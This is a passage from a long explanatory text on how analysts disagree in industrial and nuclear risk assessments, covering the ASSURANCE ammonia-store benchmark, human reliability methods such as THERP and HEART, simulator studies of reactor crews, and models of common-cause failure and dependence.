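For the truck unloading arm, team 3 split the accident into four possible causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves while still connected, a flange (the joint between two pipes) is defective, or someone connects the flanges badly. Published failure rates covered only the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Its estimate works out to one accident in about 4,800 deliveries, while the lowest estimate is one in 67 million. Without team 3, the highest estimate is 40 times the lowest.

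The organisers called team 3's estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it may have been. But a driver can move a truck too early or a worker can connect a pipe badly, and a team that omits such errors because no database lists them is in effect guessing that their probability is zero. The project had no way to determine whether that guess was better than team 3's.

Two teams gave high estimates for the ship arm, 8.0 × 10⁻³ and 5.0 × 10⁻³ a year, so dropping the higher one would still leave a nearly 400-fold range.

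### Agreement on the ranking, and a team that counted barriers

The six teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely. Four ranked the ship unloading arm first, and the other two chose pipes. Lauridsen and colleagues reported that all the teams agreed that the rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely. This slightly overstates the agreement, because team 4's first estimate for the 10-inch pipe was even lower.

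This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the middle estimates for the ship arm and the truck's tank were about 25,000 times apart. A team could be wrong about both by a factor of 100 and still rank them correctly. A reliable ranking helps in deciding what to repair first, but it doesn't show whether the store is safe enough, because all the estimates could be a thousand times too low without changing the order.

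Team 6 counted barriers instead of estimating frequencies. The number of barriers was the number of independent faults needed to cause an accident. The team rated an accident "improbable" if it needed three faults and "highly improbable" if it needed more.

This nearly reversed the ranking. Team 6 counted only one or two barriers for the truck's tank, so it ranked that accident among the most likely. It placed the ship arm in the "highly improbable" group. Counting barriers gives a thick steel wall the same weight as a tired operator. In the earlier tank example, though, spill frequencies for the same three safeguards differed by a factor of a thousand, depending on how often each one failed. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the number of barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is.

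Barrier counting still has some merit, because it requires no invented numbers and a reader can check the count. The organisers also had no accident data to judge it by, only the other teams' estimates, which were themselves flawed. But the method depends on the barriers being independent, and the tank's alarm and valve were not.

### An earlier exercise and a later one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had run a similar exercise between 1988 and 1990. Eleven teams assessed an ammonia store with a sea terminal and a refrigerated tank of the same size. Maggi, Verna and Stevens, in *Case Studies Illustrate the Benefits of Simulation Modeling*, report that the results differed by more than five orders of magnitude. They say the ASSURANCE teams did somewhat better, differing by two orders of magnitude on societal risk, the frequency of accidents that kill a given number of people.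 Pasman and Fabiano agree that the spread was smaller but think its root causes remained.

The eleven teams used two main approaches, according to *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008). Most searched the process systematically for faults that could lead to a release. Four started from a list of every plausible break in a pipe or vessel and took frequencies mainly from historical data. Results differed considerably between the two approaches, and also among teams that used the same one. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the consultancy Technica and the Dutch environment ministry planned to run the same software in the same quick mode, so that any difference would come from the people using it. Markert and colleagues say that the disagreements in the exercise as a whole could not be traced in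 enough detail, which is why ASSURANCE followed.

Neither exercise could show which team was closest to the truth, because nobody knows how often that store's pipes will break. Researchers can, however, measure how ammonia spreads after a release. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 teams from Europe and North America used computer models to predict the downwind concentrations that researchers had recorded in outdoor ammonia release trials in the 1980s and 1990s. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports that at any given distance the predictions covered a range of up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measured values.

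This time the organisers supplied the inputs. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III (JRIII) Model Inter-Comparison Exercise* lists four successive instruction documents, the last written because some predictions turned out to depend on the assumed shape of the gas cloud at its source. Five of the teams ran versions of the same commercial program, PHAST. Gant found that in most cases where teams shared a model, their predictions still differed.

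With appropriate inputs, however, most of the models came close enough to the measurements to meet the usual standards, and simple formulas did as well as elaborate simulations of the airflow. So the physics seems reasonably sound, and much of the disagreement comes from how people set up the calculation. This supports what the ASSURANCE organisers had concluded about judgement, in a case where results can be checked against measurements. The comparison did not cover failure frequencies, where the ASSURANCE gaps were largest.

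### Whether having no stake makes a difference

This suggests that estimates can differ enormously even when nobody has a reason to prefer a high or low one. If so, a large gap between two assessments is not in itself evidence that either team was dishonest or under pressure.

Some teams had an interest in a method or an industry, but this gave them no reason to want a particular answer for an anonymous store in an invented landscape. Some sold or maintained the software they were using, or came from countries whose regulators favour a particular method, and in the earlier exercise CORDIS lists a joint team from the firm Vinçotte and the chemical company Solvay. Teams had even less at stake in the dispersion exercise, which the British safety regulator, HSE (2022), described as "not a competition but a collaborative effort", and their predictions still varied by a factor of ten or more.

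A better objection is that the 20,000-fold gaps concern single accidents, while the Kansas estimates were totals. Adding up each ASSURANCE team's first-round frequencies gives totals from one accident in about 4,100 years to one in about 90, a factor of only 45. The most likely accidents make up most of a total, so even a large disagreement about a very rare one barely affects it. The two Kansas assessments differed by a factor of about 1,100 in their yearly estimates. The comparison is rough, because the ASSURANCE totals combine accidents of very different sizes and the Kansas design had changed. Still, ASSURANCE does not show that neutral teams would have produced a gap as large as the one in Kansas. The eleven-team exercise is better evidence for that, because its final risk estimates spanned five orders of magnitude, although that range also includes disagreement about how the gas spreads.

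Neither the size of a gap between estimates nor a consistent lean in one direction can establish bias. A lean can come from a team's habits, such as a policy of guessing high when data are missing. In the first round of ASSURANCE, team 3 gave the highest estimate for nine of the eleven accidents, though it had nothing to gain from doing so. The Kansas analysts sometimes leaned towards low values, which may raise suspicion of a motive but doesn't prove one. A reviewer has to go through the assumptions one at a time and ask whether the evidence supports each of them, as the National Research Council did with the respirators.

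These gaps arose even though the organisers had excluded detailed analysis of human and managerial factors from the project. A separate human reliability exercise, also run from the Joint Research Centre's site at Ispra in Italy, covered those factors.

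## Human error probabilities and why analysts disagree on them

To include people in a risk assessment, an analyst needs a human error probability for each task they might fail at. If operators hear an alarm 2,000 times and fail to respond ten times, the probability is 0.005, or 1 in 200. This is a probability per attempt, so the analyst also has to estimate how often the task comes up.

*A Guide to Practical Human Reliability Assessment* cites Alan Swain's definition of a human error as an action, or a failure to act, that exceeds some limit of acceptability. Swain helped develop one of the best-known methods for estimating human error probabilities. His definition leaves out what the person was trying to do, but an analyst can't ignore that, because people fail for different reasons and a measure that prevents one kind of failure may do nothing to prevent another.

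The overfilled tank illustrates four kinds of human error. An operator who means to close the inlet but turns the valve next to it makes a slip. One who decides the alarm is false because it was false last week makes a wrong diagnosis. One who knows the alarm is real but lets the tank fill for another ten minutes to finish a delivery deliberately breaks a rule. In each case somebody may still notice the rising level in time, and the fourth kind, a failure to recover, occurs when nobody does. Clear labels on the valves would prevent some slips but would not help the operator who thinks the alarm is false.

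Slips in routine work are common enough to count. Wrong diagnoses and rule-breaking are harder to estimate, because a diagnosis depends on the details of an accident that may never have happened, and rule-breaking depends on what people gain by it. Models also tend to leave some errors out. He, Andersson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Errors of Commission in HRA* that most assessments treat a failure to follow a procedure as an omission, meaning that the operator does not respond. An operator who confidently does the wrong thing can cause a different and worse accident, which such a model may not include.

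An event in the event tree is also usually larger than one error. "The operators fail to start emergency cooling" may cover a dozen steps, some of which matter more than others. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) note in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* that the American engineering standard does not specify how finely to divide such an event, and they suspect that this is still a significant source of disagreement.

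### How THERP turns a task into a number

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is one of the oldest methods of human reliability analysis. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set it out in draft for the nuclear industry. The handbook gives estimated error probabilities for small actions, such as setting a rotary control or reading a digital display, and the analyst combines these to estimate the error probability for a larger task.

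Suppose an analyst applies the method to the tank's operator. The numbers here are invented and do not come from the handbook.

The analyst first divides the response into two steps, noticing the alarm and closing the right valve, and looks up a base value for each. The analyst doubles both values because it is a night shift and other alarms are sounding, then considers whether each error could be corrected. Nobody else is in the control room to hear an alarm the operator misses, but an operator who closes the wrong valve has an even chance of seeing that the level is still rising and correcting the mistake.

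| | Notice the alarm | Close the right valve |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Doubled for the conditions | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Chance that nobody corrects the error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of failure | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The operator has to get both steps right, so the chance of failure is 1 − (0.998 × 0.997), or about 0.005, which is the 1 in 200 from the original example. THERP also has rules for raising the probability of failing a step when the operator has already failed an earlier one.

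Each base value in the handbook has an "error factor" that describes the value's uncertainty. A base value of 0.003 with an error factor of 3 means a range from 0.001 to 0.009. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) reports that these ranges came entirely from expert judgement.

Every line of the table involves a choice. A cautious analyst might decide that the valve is one of several that look alike, use a base value of 0.01 for that step, multiply the values for both steps by five for stress, and assume that no errors are corrected. This gives a failure probability of 5.5%. A more optimistic analyst might use 0.001 for both steps, make no adjustment for the conditions, and assume that someone corrects nine errors in ten. This gives 0.02%. The first estimate is about 270 times the second, although both analysts used the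 same method for the same operator.

This 270-fold difference would change the tank's estimated spill frequency only elevenfold. If the safeguards are independent, as in the original calculation, the tank would spill once in about 17,000 years on the cautious estimate and once in about 192,000 years on the optimistic one. A better operator can help only so much, because the alarm also fails when the level sensor reads too low. The full 270-fold difference would carry through to the final result if the operator's response were the only protection between the overfilling and the next safeguard.

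### SLIM, HEART and IDHEAS-ECA

The Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM) relies on expert judgment rather than a table of error rates for small actions. A panel of judges rates the conditions of a task, such as training and time pressure, and weights the ratings by importance to give a single score. The analyst then converts the score to a probability using two reference tasks whose error rates are already known. If tasks that score 20 and 80 out of 100 have error rates of 0.1 and 0.001, a task that scores 50 gets 0.01, because the score is linear in the logarithm of the error rate. The result therefore depends heavily on the two reference tasks.

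The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) is quicker. The analyst chooses one of nine general types of task, such as a "complex task requiring high level of comprehension and skill", and then raises its base error probability for any of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. According to Greco and colleagues, HEART is the only established method whose ranges come from data on human performance and not mainly from judgement. That is an advantage, but the analyst still has to decide which of the nine broad descriptions fits the task.

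The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff published a newer method in 2022 as *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. It divides a crew's response into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, doing it, and coordinating with other teams. The analyst uses up to 20 factors to estimate the chance of failure at each part that applies, and separately estimates the chance that the crew runs out of time.

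Three of the factors set the base probability: how familiar the situation is, how good the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 adjust it. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

P = [1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R,

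where each b is a base probability, each w is the weight of an adjusting factor, and R is the credit for recovery.

The second bracket adds the effects of the factors together, while most older methods multiply them. Take a base probability of 0.01, no credit for recovery, and three bad conditions with weights of 5, 4 and 5. Adding the amount by which each weight exceeds 1 gives a multiplier of 1 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 12 and a failure probability of 0.12. Multiplying the weights gives a multiplier of 100 and a failure probability of 1. In SPAR-H, a simpler method that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses, multiplication can produce a "probability" above 1.

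Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers of such methods about the choice between multiplying and adding. The developers mostly had no strong views and said multiplying was a historical convention. The published studies that tested the question seemed to favour adding. So part of the disagreement between methods comes from a decision that few people ever defended. That part is largest for tasks with several things wrong at once, which are often the ones that matter most in an accident.

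### Fifteen teams, three rounds

In the 1980s, the Joint Research Centre at Ispra organised the Human Factors Reliability Benchmark Exercise, which Boring and colleagues describe in their review. Fifteen teams from industry, electricity companies, regulators and research institutes took part in at least some of it. They studied the systems that feed water to the steam generators of a German nuclear reactor. One of the two tasks they analysed was routine testing and maintenance, which staff did by following written procedures. All the teams received the same documents and a video of the control panels, and saw the answers to one another's questions.

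In the first round, each team chose its own method. The teams divided the work so differently, or focused on such different parts of it, that the organisers could hardly compare the results.

For the second round, the organisers fixed many of the assumptions and specified two errors: failing to notice that a valve had not closed, and leaving vent valves open after the test. They also told the teams to use THERP and SLIM. The estimates still varied widely. Poucet, who wrote the exercise's final report, blamed differences in how the teams interpreted the event, how finely they divided it, which actions they considered necessary, and how they treated recovery and dependence.

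In the third round, the organisers chose a single error, the failure to notice the valve, and did every step of the analysis except putting in the numbers, which left the teams almost nothing to interpret. The range of estimates narrowed, but considerable differences remained. Some teams used different THERP tables, and teams that used the same table often chose different entries.

Across the whole exercise, estimates in many cases differed by several orders of magnitude even without differences in modelling. In the ASSURANCE rerun, fixing the pipe lengths and hours removed most of the gap for some pipes, because many teams then looked up the same failure rate. Here, looking up a value also took judgement, because "reads an indicator incorrectly" and "fails to check a display" might both describe the same mistake, whereas a pipe's diameter leaves little doubt about which row of a table to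 use.

More detailed work did not necessarily help, as the teams that divided the task most finely tended to miss the most important errors. THERP and SLIM gave similar results partly because some teams had used THERP values for their reference tasks in SLIM, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The other task involved a loss of outside power. The crew had 40 minutes to work out what was happening and choose a response before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. The organisers did not standardise the analysis of this task, and the estimates again differed considerably. They varied most when teams used a method that derives the probability from the time available.

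Boring and colleagues note that the exercise's organisers compared single estimates without their uncertainty ranges, some of which may have overlapped, and did not record how experienced the teams were with SLIM. The organisers also had no observed error rates to compare the results with, so the exercise shows that the analysts disagreed, but not how wrong they were.

### Tests against observed error rates

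For a test in the 1990s, Barry Kirwan chose 30 errors from a database of human performance. Researchers had observed the rates of all but one of them in working plants or simulators. He gave 30 experienced analysts two days to estimate the rates. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART, and ten used JHEDI, a related method from the British nuclear industry.

On average, 72% of an analyst's estimates were within a factor of ten of the observed rate, and no analyst had less than 60% within that range. For about 77% of the analysts, the correlation between estimated and observed rates was statistically significant. These results are much better than the Ispra exercise would suggest, and they show that the methods provide real information about error rates.

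A factor of ten either way is still a wide margin, however. If the true rate of an error is 0.01, estimates of 0.001 and 0.1 both count as correct. If the inaccuracies in analysts' estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the truth, a 72% success rate means that two independent analysts would differ by more than a factor of ten about 45% of the time. If an assessment multiplied three such estimates with independent inaccuracies, the product would be within a factor of ten of the truth slightly less than half the time.

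The analysts judged their own accuracy correctly only 23% of the time, and they were underconfident as often as overconfident. A reviewer therefore can't learn much from how sure an analyst sounds. Kirwan's scenarios covered maintenance and familiar, rule-based work, but not the diagnosis of unfamiliar accidents, which is arguably the hardest thing to estimate.

Bernhard Zimolong measured an error rate by having 48 people run a simulated production line under 12 combinations of motivation, workload and information. He counted an error whenever a machine broke down because they had not stopped it for maintenance in time. The observed rate was 0.029. SLIM gave 0.037, and THERP gave 0.016 or 0.024, depending on whether the analyst adjusted for the conditions with a factor of two or three. All three estimates were within a factor of two of the observed rate.

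The judges did much worse at predicting which conditions would cause errors. Their ranking of the 12 conditions correlated only 0.38 with the actual ranking, and they expected workload to matter most, when motivation and information mattered more. So they could get the average about right without understanding what caused the errors, which is a problem for a manager who wants to know what to fix. The judges were not experts, though, so a trained panel might have done better. It is also debatable whether Zimolong was measuring errors. Participants could complete more parts by delaying maintenance, so many of the "errors" may have been deliberate, in the sense used for the tank.

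In a third test, from aviation, Maguire used HEART to estimate errors in landing, hovering and transit flights. He compared the results with US Army accident records, which he adjusted because pilots rarely report errors that cause no incident. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the adjusted figures. This is encouraging for a method designed for nuclear plants, although the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

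### Predictions compared with real crews

None of these tests covered trained crews dealing with an emergency, which is what analysts most need to predict when they assess reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports a test that did, carried out at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators responded to accidents in a full-scale control room simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how often the crews would fail at particular tasks and why. The crews did not know what accidents to expect, and the staff who analysed their performance did not know the predictions.

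There were two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version. In one, a tube in a steam generator burst and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. In the complex version of this accident, the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak were missing, and 7 of the 14 crews failed to isolate the generator in time.

In the other, the steam generators lose their water supply. Before they run dry, the crew should switch to "bleed and feed", which means releasing hot water from the reactor and pumping in cold. Under the procedure, they should start when the level is low in two of the three generators. In the complex version, two of the three gauges were faulty, so the crews would never see this signal. Simulator problems left usable results from only ten crews, and seven of these failed to start in time. Two of the three that succeeded did so by accident,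 because they had let the pressure rise too high, which triggered a different instruction to start. Counting failures gives a rate of 70%, but only one crew in ten recognised the problem in time.

The organisers defined the tasks very precisely, but the predictions still varied. Even after they excluded the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the rest spanned up to about two orders of magnitude for the burst tube and about one for the loss of water. At least one of the extreme values came from an incorrect assumption.

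Many teams underestimated the error probabilities for the hardest tasks. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Dang and colleagues connect this with two methods in particular. One is ASEP, a faster version of THERP whose developer expected it to overestimate risk if anything. The other combines THERP with decision trees for the causes of a wrong diagnosis. Both let the analyst leave diagnosis out of the analysis if the crew is following the correct procedure. But crews in the simulator had to keep interpreting the situation while they followed the procedure. Some were so busy trying to restore the water supply that they never questioned the gauges.

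A Mexican team's results with ASEP show how large the effect could be.

| Task | Crews that failed | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest task in the burst-tube accidents | all | 2.5% |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure, with a faulty pump | 2 of 14 | 2.5% |
| Reduce the pressure, no added fault | 1 of 14 | 0.4% |
| Start bleed and feed before the core is damaged, after missing the earlier deadline | 0 of 7 | 31% |

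The two middle results could be bad luck, since crews would do this badly about 5% of the time in each case if the estimates were right. But if crews really failed at the hardest task only once in 40 attempts, it would be practically impossible for all of them to fail. For the first three tasks, the team had assumed that a crew using the right procedure had already made the right diagnosis. For the last, it included diagnosis but assumed that the crew would have little time for it, and the estimate was probably too high. Most of the other teams also overestimated this risk. They assumed that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again, but all seven crews recovered.

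The same team, using the same method, was too optimistic about some tasks and too pessimistic about another. None of the methods gave consistently high or low estimates, so a regulator can't choose one and trust it to err on the safe side.

Some teams used methods that start by describing how the crew might fail, such as ATHEANA, which American regulators developed, and MERMOS, from the French electricity company EDF. These teams often described the crews' difficulties well, but their probabilities were no more reliable, because they had no dependable way to turn a description into a probability. The ATHEANA team did improve after seeing how its first predictions compared with what the crews did, and its adjusted predictions for the second kind of accident were very close.

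With so few crews, the study could only test high probabilities. If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%, so two estimates a thousand times apart could both fit the result. The study could therefore reveal the underestimates for hard tasks, but not which analysts were right about easy ones. The conditions were also slightly artificial, because crews worked with fewer people than usual and with computer screens that differed from the controls at their own plant.

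### Several teams using the same method

Nearly every team at Halden used a different method, so it was hard to separate the effect of the method from that of its users. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up at an American power plant with nine teams, in which at least two teams used each of the main methods. These teams could visit the plant, watch a crew in training and interview the instructors, which the Halden teams could not do.

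*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) gives the results for the four tasks that had data. Only four crews took part, and one missed a scenario.

| Difficulty of the task | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Very difficult | 4 of 4 |
| Difficult | 3 of 4 |
| Fairly difficult to difficult | 0 of 4 |
| Easy | 0 of 3 |

Most teams ranked the tasks in roughly the right order. For most tasks, estimates from teams using the same method were within about a factor of ten of each other, which was better than the organisers had expected. SPAR-H gave less consistent results than the other methods. The improvement may have come from the plant visits or from the analysts' experience, since some had taken part in the Halden study and most knew its results.

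Many teams again underestimated the hardest task, which involved a loss of cooling water to the plant's equipment and to the seals of the main reactor pumps. All four attempts at it failed. That is a small sample, but if the true failure rate were 50%, four failures out of four would happen only about 6% of the time. Liao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to teams not studying closely enough how the accident would develop, or drawing the wrong conclusions from their interviews.

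All the teams agreed on which task was easiest, but their estimates of the probability of failure on it varied a lot. The analysts apparently had no shared view of how often a trained crew fails when conditions are good. This may be the more serious problem for a probabilistic risk assessment. If the true probability is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, an accident sequence looks ten times less likely than it is, and a simulator study of this size would not detect the mistake.

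Forester and colleagues also found teams whose estimates matched although they expected the crews to fail for different reasons. One team might attribute most of the risk to the crew misunderstanding the situation, and another to mistakes in carrying out the response. If the plant then improved its training or its controls, their estimates would diverge. Much of the variation in estimates came from choices that the methods left open, such as how much credit to give for recovering from errors, how long an action takes, and which factor should cover a particular difficulty. Analysts also drew different conclusions from interviews with instructors.

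### What newer simulator data have changed

The Halden report recommended combining the best features of the existing methods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pursued this in the IDHEAS family of methods. Analysts who use IDHEAS-ECA take their base values and weights from a compiled set of data on human error, which should make the base values easier to check than figures based on a few experts' judgement.

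Two long-running programmes, SACADA and HuREX, also record how reactor crews perform in simulators. They cover modern controls and procedures, and over time they can supply far more observations than a study with 4 or 14 crews. The extra observations matter most for the easier tasks, where failures are too rare for a small study to measure. In 2021, Greco and colleagues still considered it an open question how best to turn these records into probabilities.

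Greco and colleagues were concerned that pooling the results can give false confidence. Suppose half of all crews fail at a task once in five attempts and the other half once in 500. With enough data, the estimated average would be about 10%, with a narrow range around it, but neither group fails at close to that rate. They therefore proposed a statistical model whose final range includes the differences between crews and between situations in the same category.

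More data will not remove the need for analysts' judgement. The SACADA records, for example, classify poor information as missing, misleading or conflicting, and enough observations could show how often crews fail in each case. But an analyst assessing a new accident would still have to decide which of the three applies, much as the teams at Ispra had to choose a row in a THERP table.

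## Dependence: when failures cannot simply be multiplied

An analyst who got every human error probability right could still be badly wrong about how often an accident will happen. Most serious accidents need several failures, and the analyst has to decide how those failures are related. Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other:

P(B given A) = P(B).

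The analyst can multiply P(A) by P(B) to get the chance of both failures only if the two are independent. With three or more failures, the probability of each has to stay the same whichever combination of the others has happened, so checking them in pairs is not enough.

Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. If their failures are dependent, the rate could be anything up to 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher, because the pumps can't fail together more often than either one fails. With three such pumps, multiplication could understate the rate by a factor of a million. Dependence therefore matters most in facilities with many very reliable safeguards, where multiplication also gives the most reassuring results.

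### Four ways independence fails

A shared cause can disable several safeguards at once. The tank's alarm and automatic valve, for example, both relied on one sensor. Engineers try to prevent this by using different designs for the same job, but those designs may still share a weak part, as two AI safeguards might. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed on backup pumps driven by electric motors and on those driven by steam turbines, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025).

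One failure can also trigger another. If two pumps share a load and one stops, the other has to work harder and may overheat. A fire in one building can spread to the next. A wall between the buildings would help against the fire, but not against a manufacturing fault that both pumps share.

People repeat their mistakes. A technician who sets one level sensor using a faulty gauge will probably use the same gauge for the next two. A crew that has misunderstood an accident may interpret each new reading to fit that misunderstanding.

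Finally, the analyst may take several inputs from the same doubtful source, so that if one is too low, the others are too. This state-of-knowledge correlation tripled the tank's average spill frequency even though the safeguards failed independently, but a shared cause of failure can have a much larger effect.

The Kansas analysts multiplied their probabilities as though none of these problems applied.

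### Shared failures in equipment

The simplest model of common-cause failure adds a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that disables its duplicates too. If each of two pumps fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate faults that happen to coincide. With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.0001 and 0.0000008, so the pumps fail together about once in 10,000 times instead of once in a million. The first term makes up nearly all of the total, so an error in β causes an almost proportional error in the result.

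If the pumps failed independently, adding a third would make total failure a thousand times rarer. In the beta-factor model, the shared cause disables all three, so the probability stays at about 1 in 10,000. The model is too pessimistic for large groups of components, because real shared faults often affect only some of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard plant models use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which has separate fractions for failures that affect one component, two components, and so on.

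More fractions require more data, and common-cause failures are rare. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2019) explains that most countries have too few for a meaningful analysis, so several pool their records. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 341 in its database for 1989 to 2021, or about ten a year. With so few, it starts with an average over all types of component and all causes, then adjusts this using recent failures of the component in question. It acknowledges that the result could be too high or too low, and plans to use separate starting averages for pumps, valves, strainers and emergency generators. For now, the estimates for a pump and a circuit breaker depend partly on the same events, so an error in the starting average would affect both.

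Analysts have to judge which components belong in the same group, and more data would not settle the question. The Commission advises them to group components that are similar enough to use the same failure rate and keep the rest separate. Grouping two diesel generators of different designs may overstate the risk, since the difference gives some protection. Separating them treats them as independent, which the Commission accepts understates the risk, because the same staff may maintain both in similar conditions. In the two-pump example, this decision changes the answer by a factor of 100, and two competent analysts could easily make it differently.

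For faults like the one at Sequoyah, the Commission recommends leaving the shared part out of the model and treating it as an uncertainty, because there are too few cases to estimate it from. It also leaves out common-cause failures between different systems in the same reactor. Both omissions have practical reasons, but both lower the estimated risk.

### When one human error follows another

For human errors, most analysts still use the rules in THERP, the method that breaks a task into small steps. The rules define five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability of an error when the person or crew has just made the previous one. In these formulas, N is the probability of the error on its own. The last two columns give the results when N is 0.001 for each of three successive errors, such as setting three sensors wrongly.

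| Dependence | Chance of the next error | If N = 0.001 | All three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.051 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.144 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻³ |

The first error has a probability of 0.001 in every row, and each of the other two has the probability in the third column. At low dependence, for example, the chance of all three errors is 0.001 × 0.051 × 0.051.

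The analyst's most important decision is whether to allow for any dependence, because moving from zero to low dependence raises the result by a factor of about 2,600, while moving from low to complete dependence raises it by a factor of less than 400.

The five formulas are really one, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out. Each is a weighted average of N and 1,

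P(next error) = a + (1 − a)N,

where a is 0, 5%, 14%, 50% or 100%. When N is small, a accounts for almost all of the result. If better training cut N to 0.0001, three independent errors would become a thousand times rarer. At low dependence they would become only about ten times rarer, because the second and third errors would each still have a probability of about 5%.

Analysts choose a level of dependence by asking whether the same people perform both tasks, how close together the tasks are in time and place, and whether anything new would alert the crew between them. The level also depends on who is checking whom. In an example from Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* (2024), a supervisor checking an operator in a newly formed crew might count as low dependence, while an operator checking a supervisor might count as high because people are reluctant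 to question their superiors, especially under stress.

Analysts using THERP consider only the task immediately before the one they are assessing, and assume that performing a task correctly ends the run of errors. That assumption seems doubtful when a crew has misunderstood the whole situation, since it could carry out a routine step correctly and still get the next decision wrong. Analysts can also overestimate dependence. In the Halden simulator study, most teams of analysts expected crews that had missed one deadline to miss the next, but all seven of those crews recovered.

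Yang and Park report that THERP's developers gave no documented basis for these percentages and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they got values from about 20% to 100%, all well above THERP's figures for low and moderate dependence.

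This is weak evidence that analysts have been underestimating dependence for decades. Each pair had only 12 to 16 participants, and one of the two estimates of 100% rests on a single student who failed both actions. Every pair listed had at least one student who failed both, and a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero. Yang and Park also assumed that the students' basic error rate was 0.1%, although the students failed the first action of each pair 6% to 33% of the time. With a basic rate of 10%, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to 11%. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary and are collecting more data.

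### A floor under the product

Multiplying the probabilities of a string of human errors can produce an extremely small number. *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which three errors have probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01, which multiply to 1 in 100 million. Allowing for dependence raises the second and third probabilities to 0.5 and 0.06, and the product to 3 in 10,000, which is 30,000 times higher.

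To keep the calculation manageable, the software discards combinations of failures whose estimated probability is below a cut-off, such as one in a trillion a year. If the analyst has wrongly treated human errors as independent, the estimate may be so low that the software discards the combination before anyone checks it. Grobbelaar and colleagues therefore first run the model with the probability of every human error set to 1, or as close to 1 as the computer can handle, and list the combinations that remain. One model with 89 human errors produced 1,292 combinations to check, and another with 160 produced 24,331.

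Nobody can study 24,000 combinations closely, so many nuclear analysts set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces this practice to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide. The guide suggested that, without a justification, the combined probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000, since it is hard to rule out "random events such as even a heart attack". This minimum may have been meant to prompt analysts to recheck very low figures, but many took it as an absolute limit. The Commission still recommends it, but allows lower values where there is good reason to expect little or no dependence between the errors, for example because a new shift takes over between the two actions.

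For the three errors, each with probability 0.001, the floor raises the estimate that assumes independence from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, a factor of 10,000. It raises the low-dependence estimate about fourfold and leaves the estimates for higher levels of dependence unchanged.

The main argument for a floor is that the methods leave out factors found in real accidents, such as crew illness, unfinished repairs and a poor safety culture. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 incidents at nuclear plants, most of which involved six to twelve small failures that mattered only in combination. The quality of dependence analysis also varies a lot between plants, and a floor limits how far a poor analysis can underestimate risk.

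But Presley and colleagues say that neither 10⁻⁵ nor the other common choice, 10⁻⁶, has a particular technical basis, and that both are convenient partly because they match the risk thresholds regulators commonly use. An arbitrary number at the threshold can therefore determine whether a plant passes.

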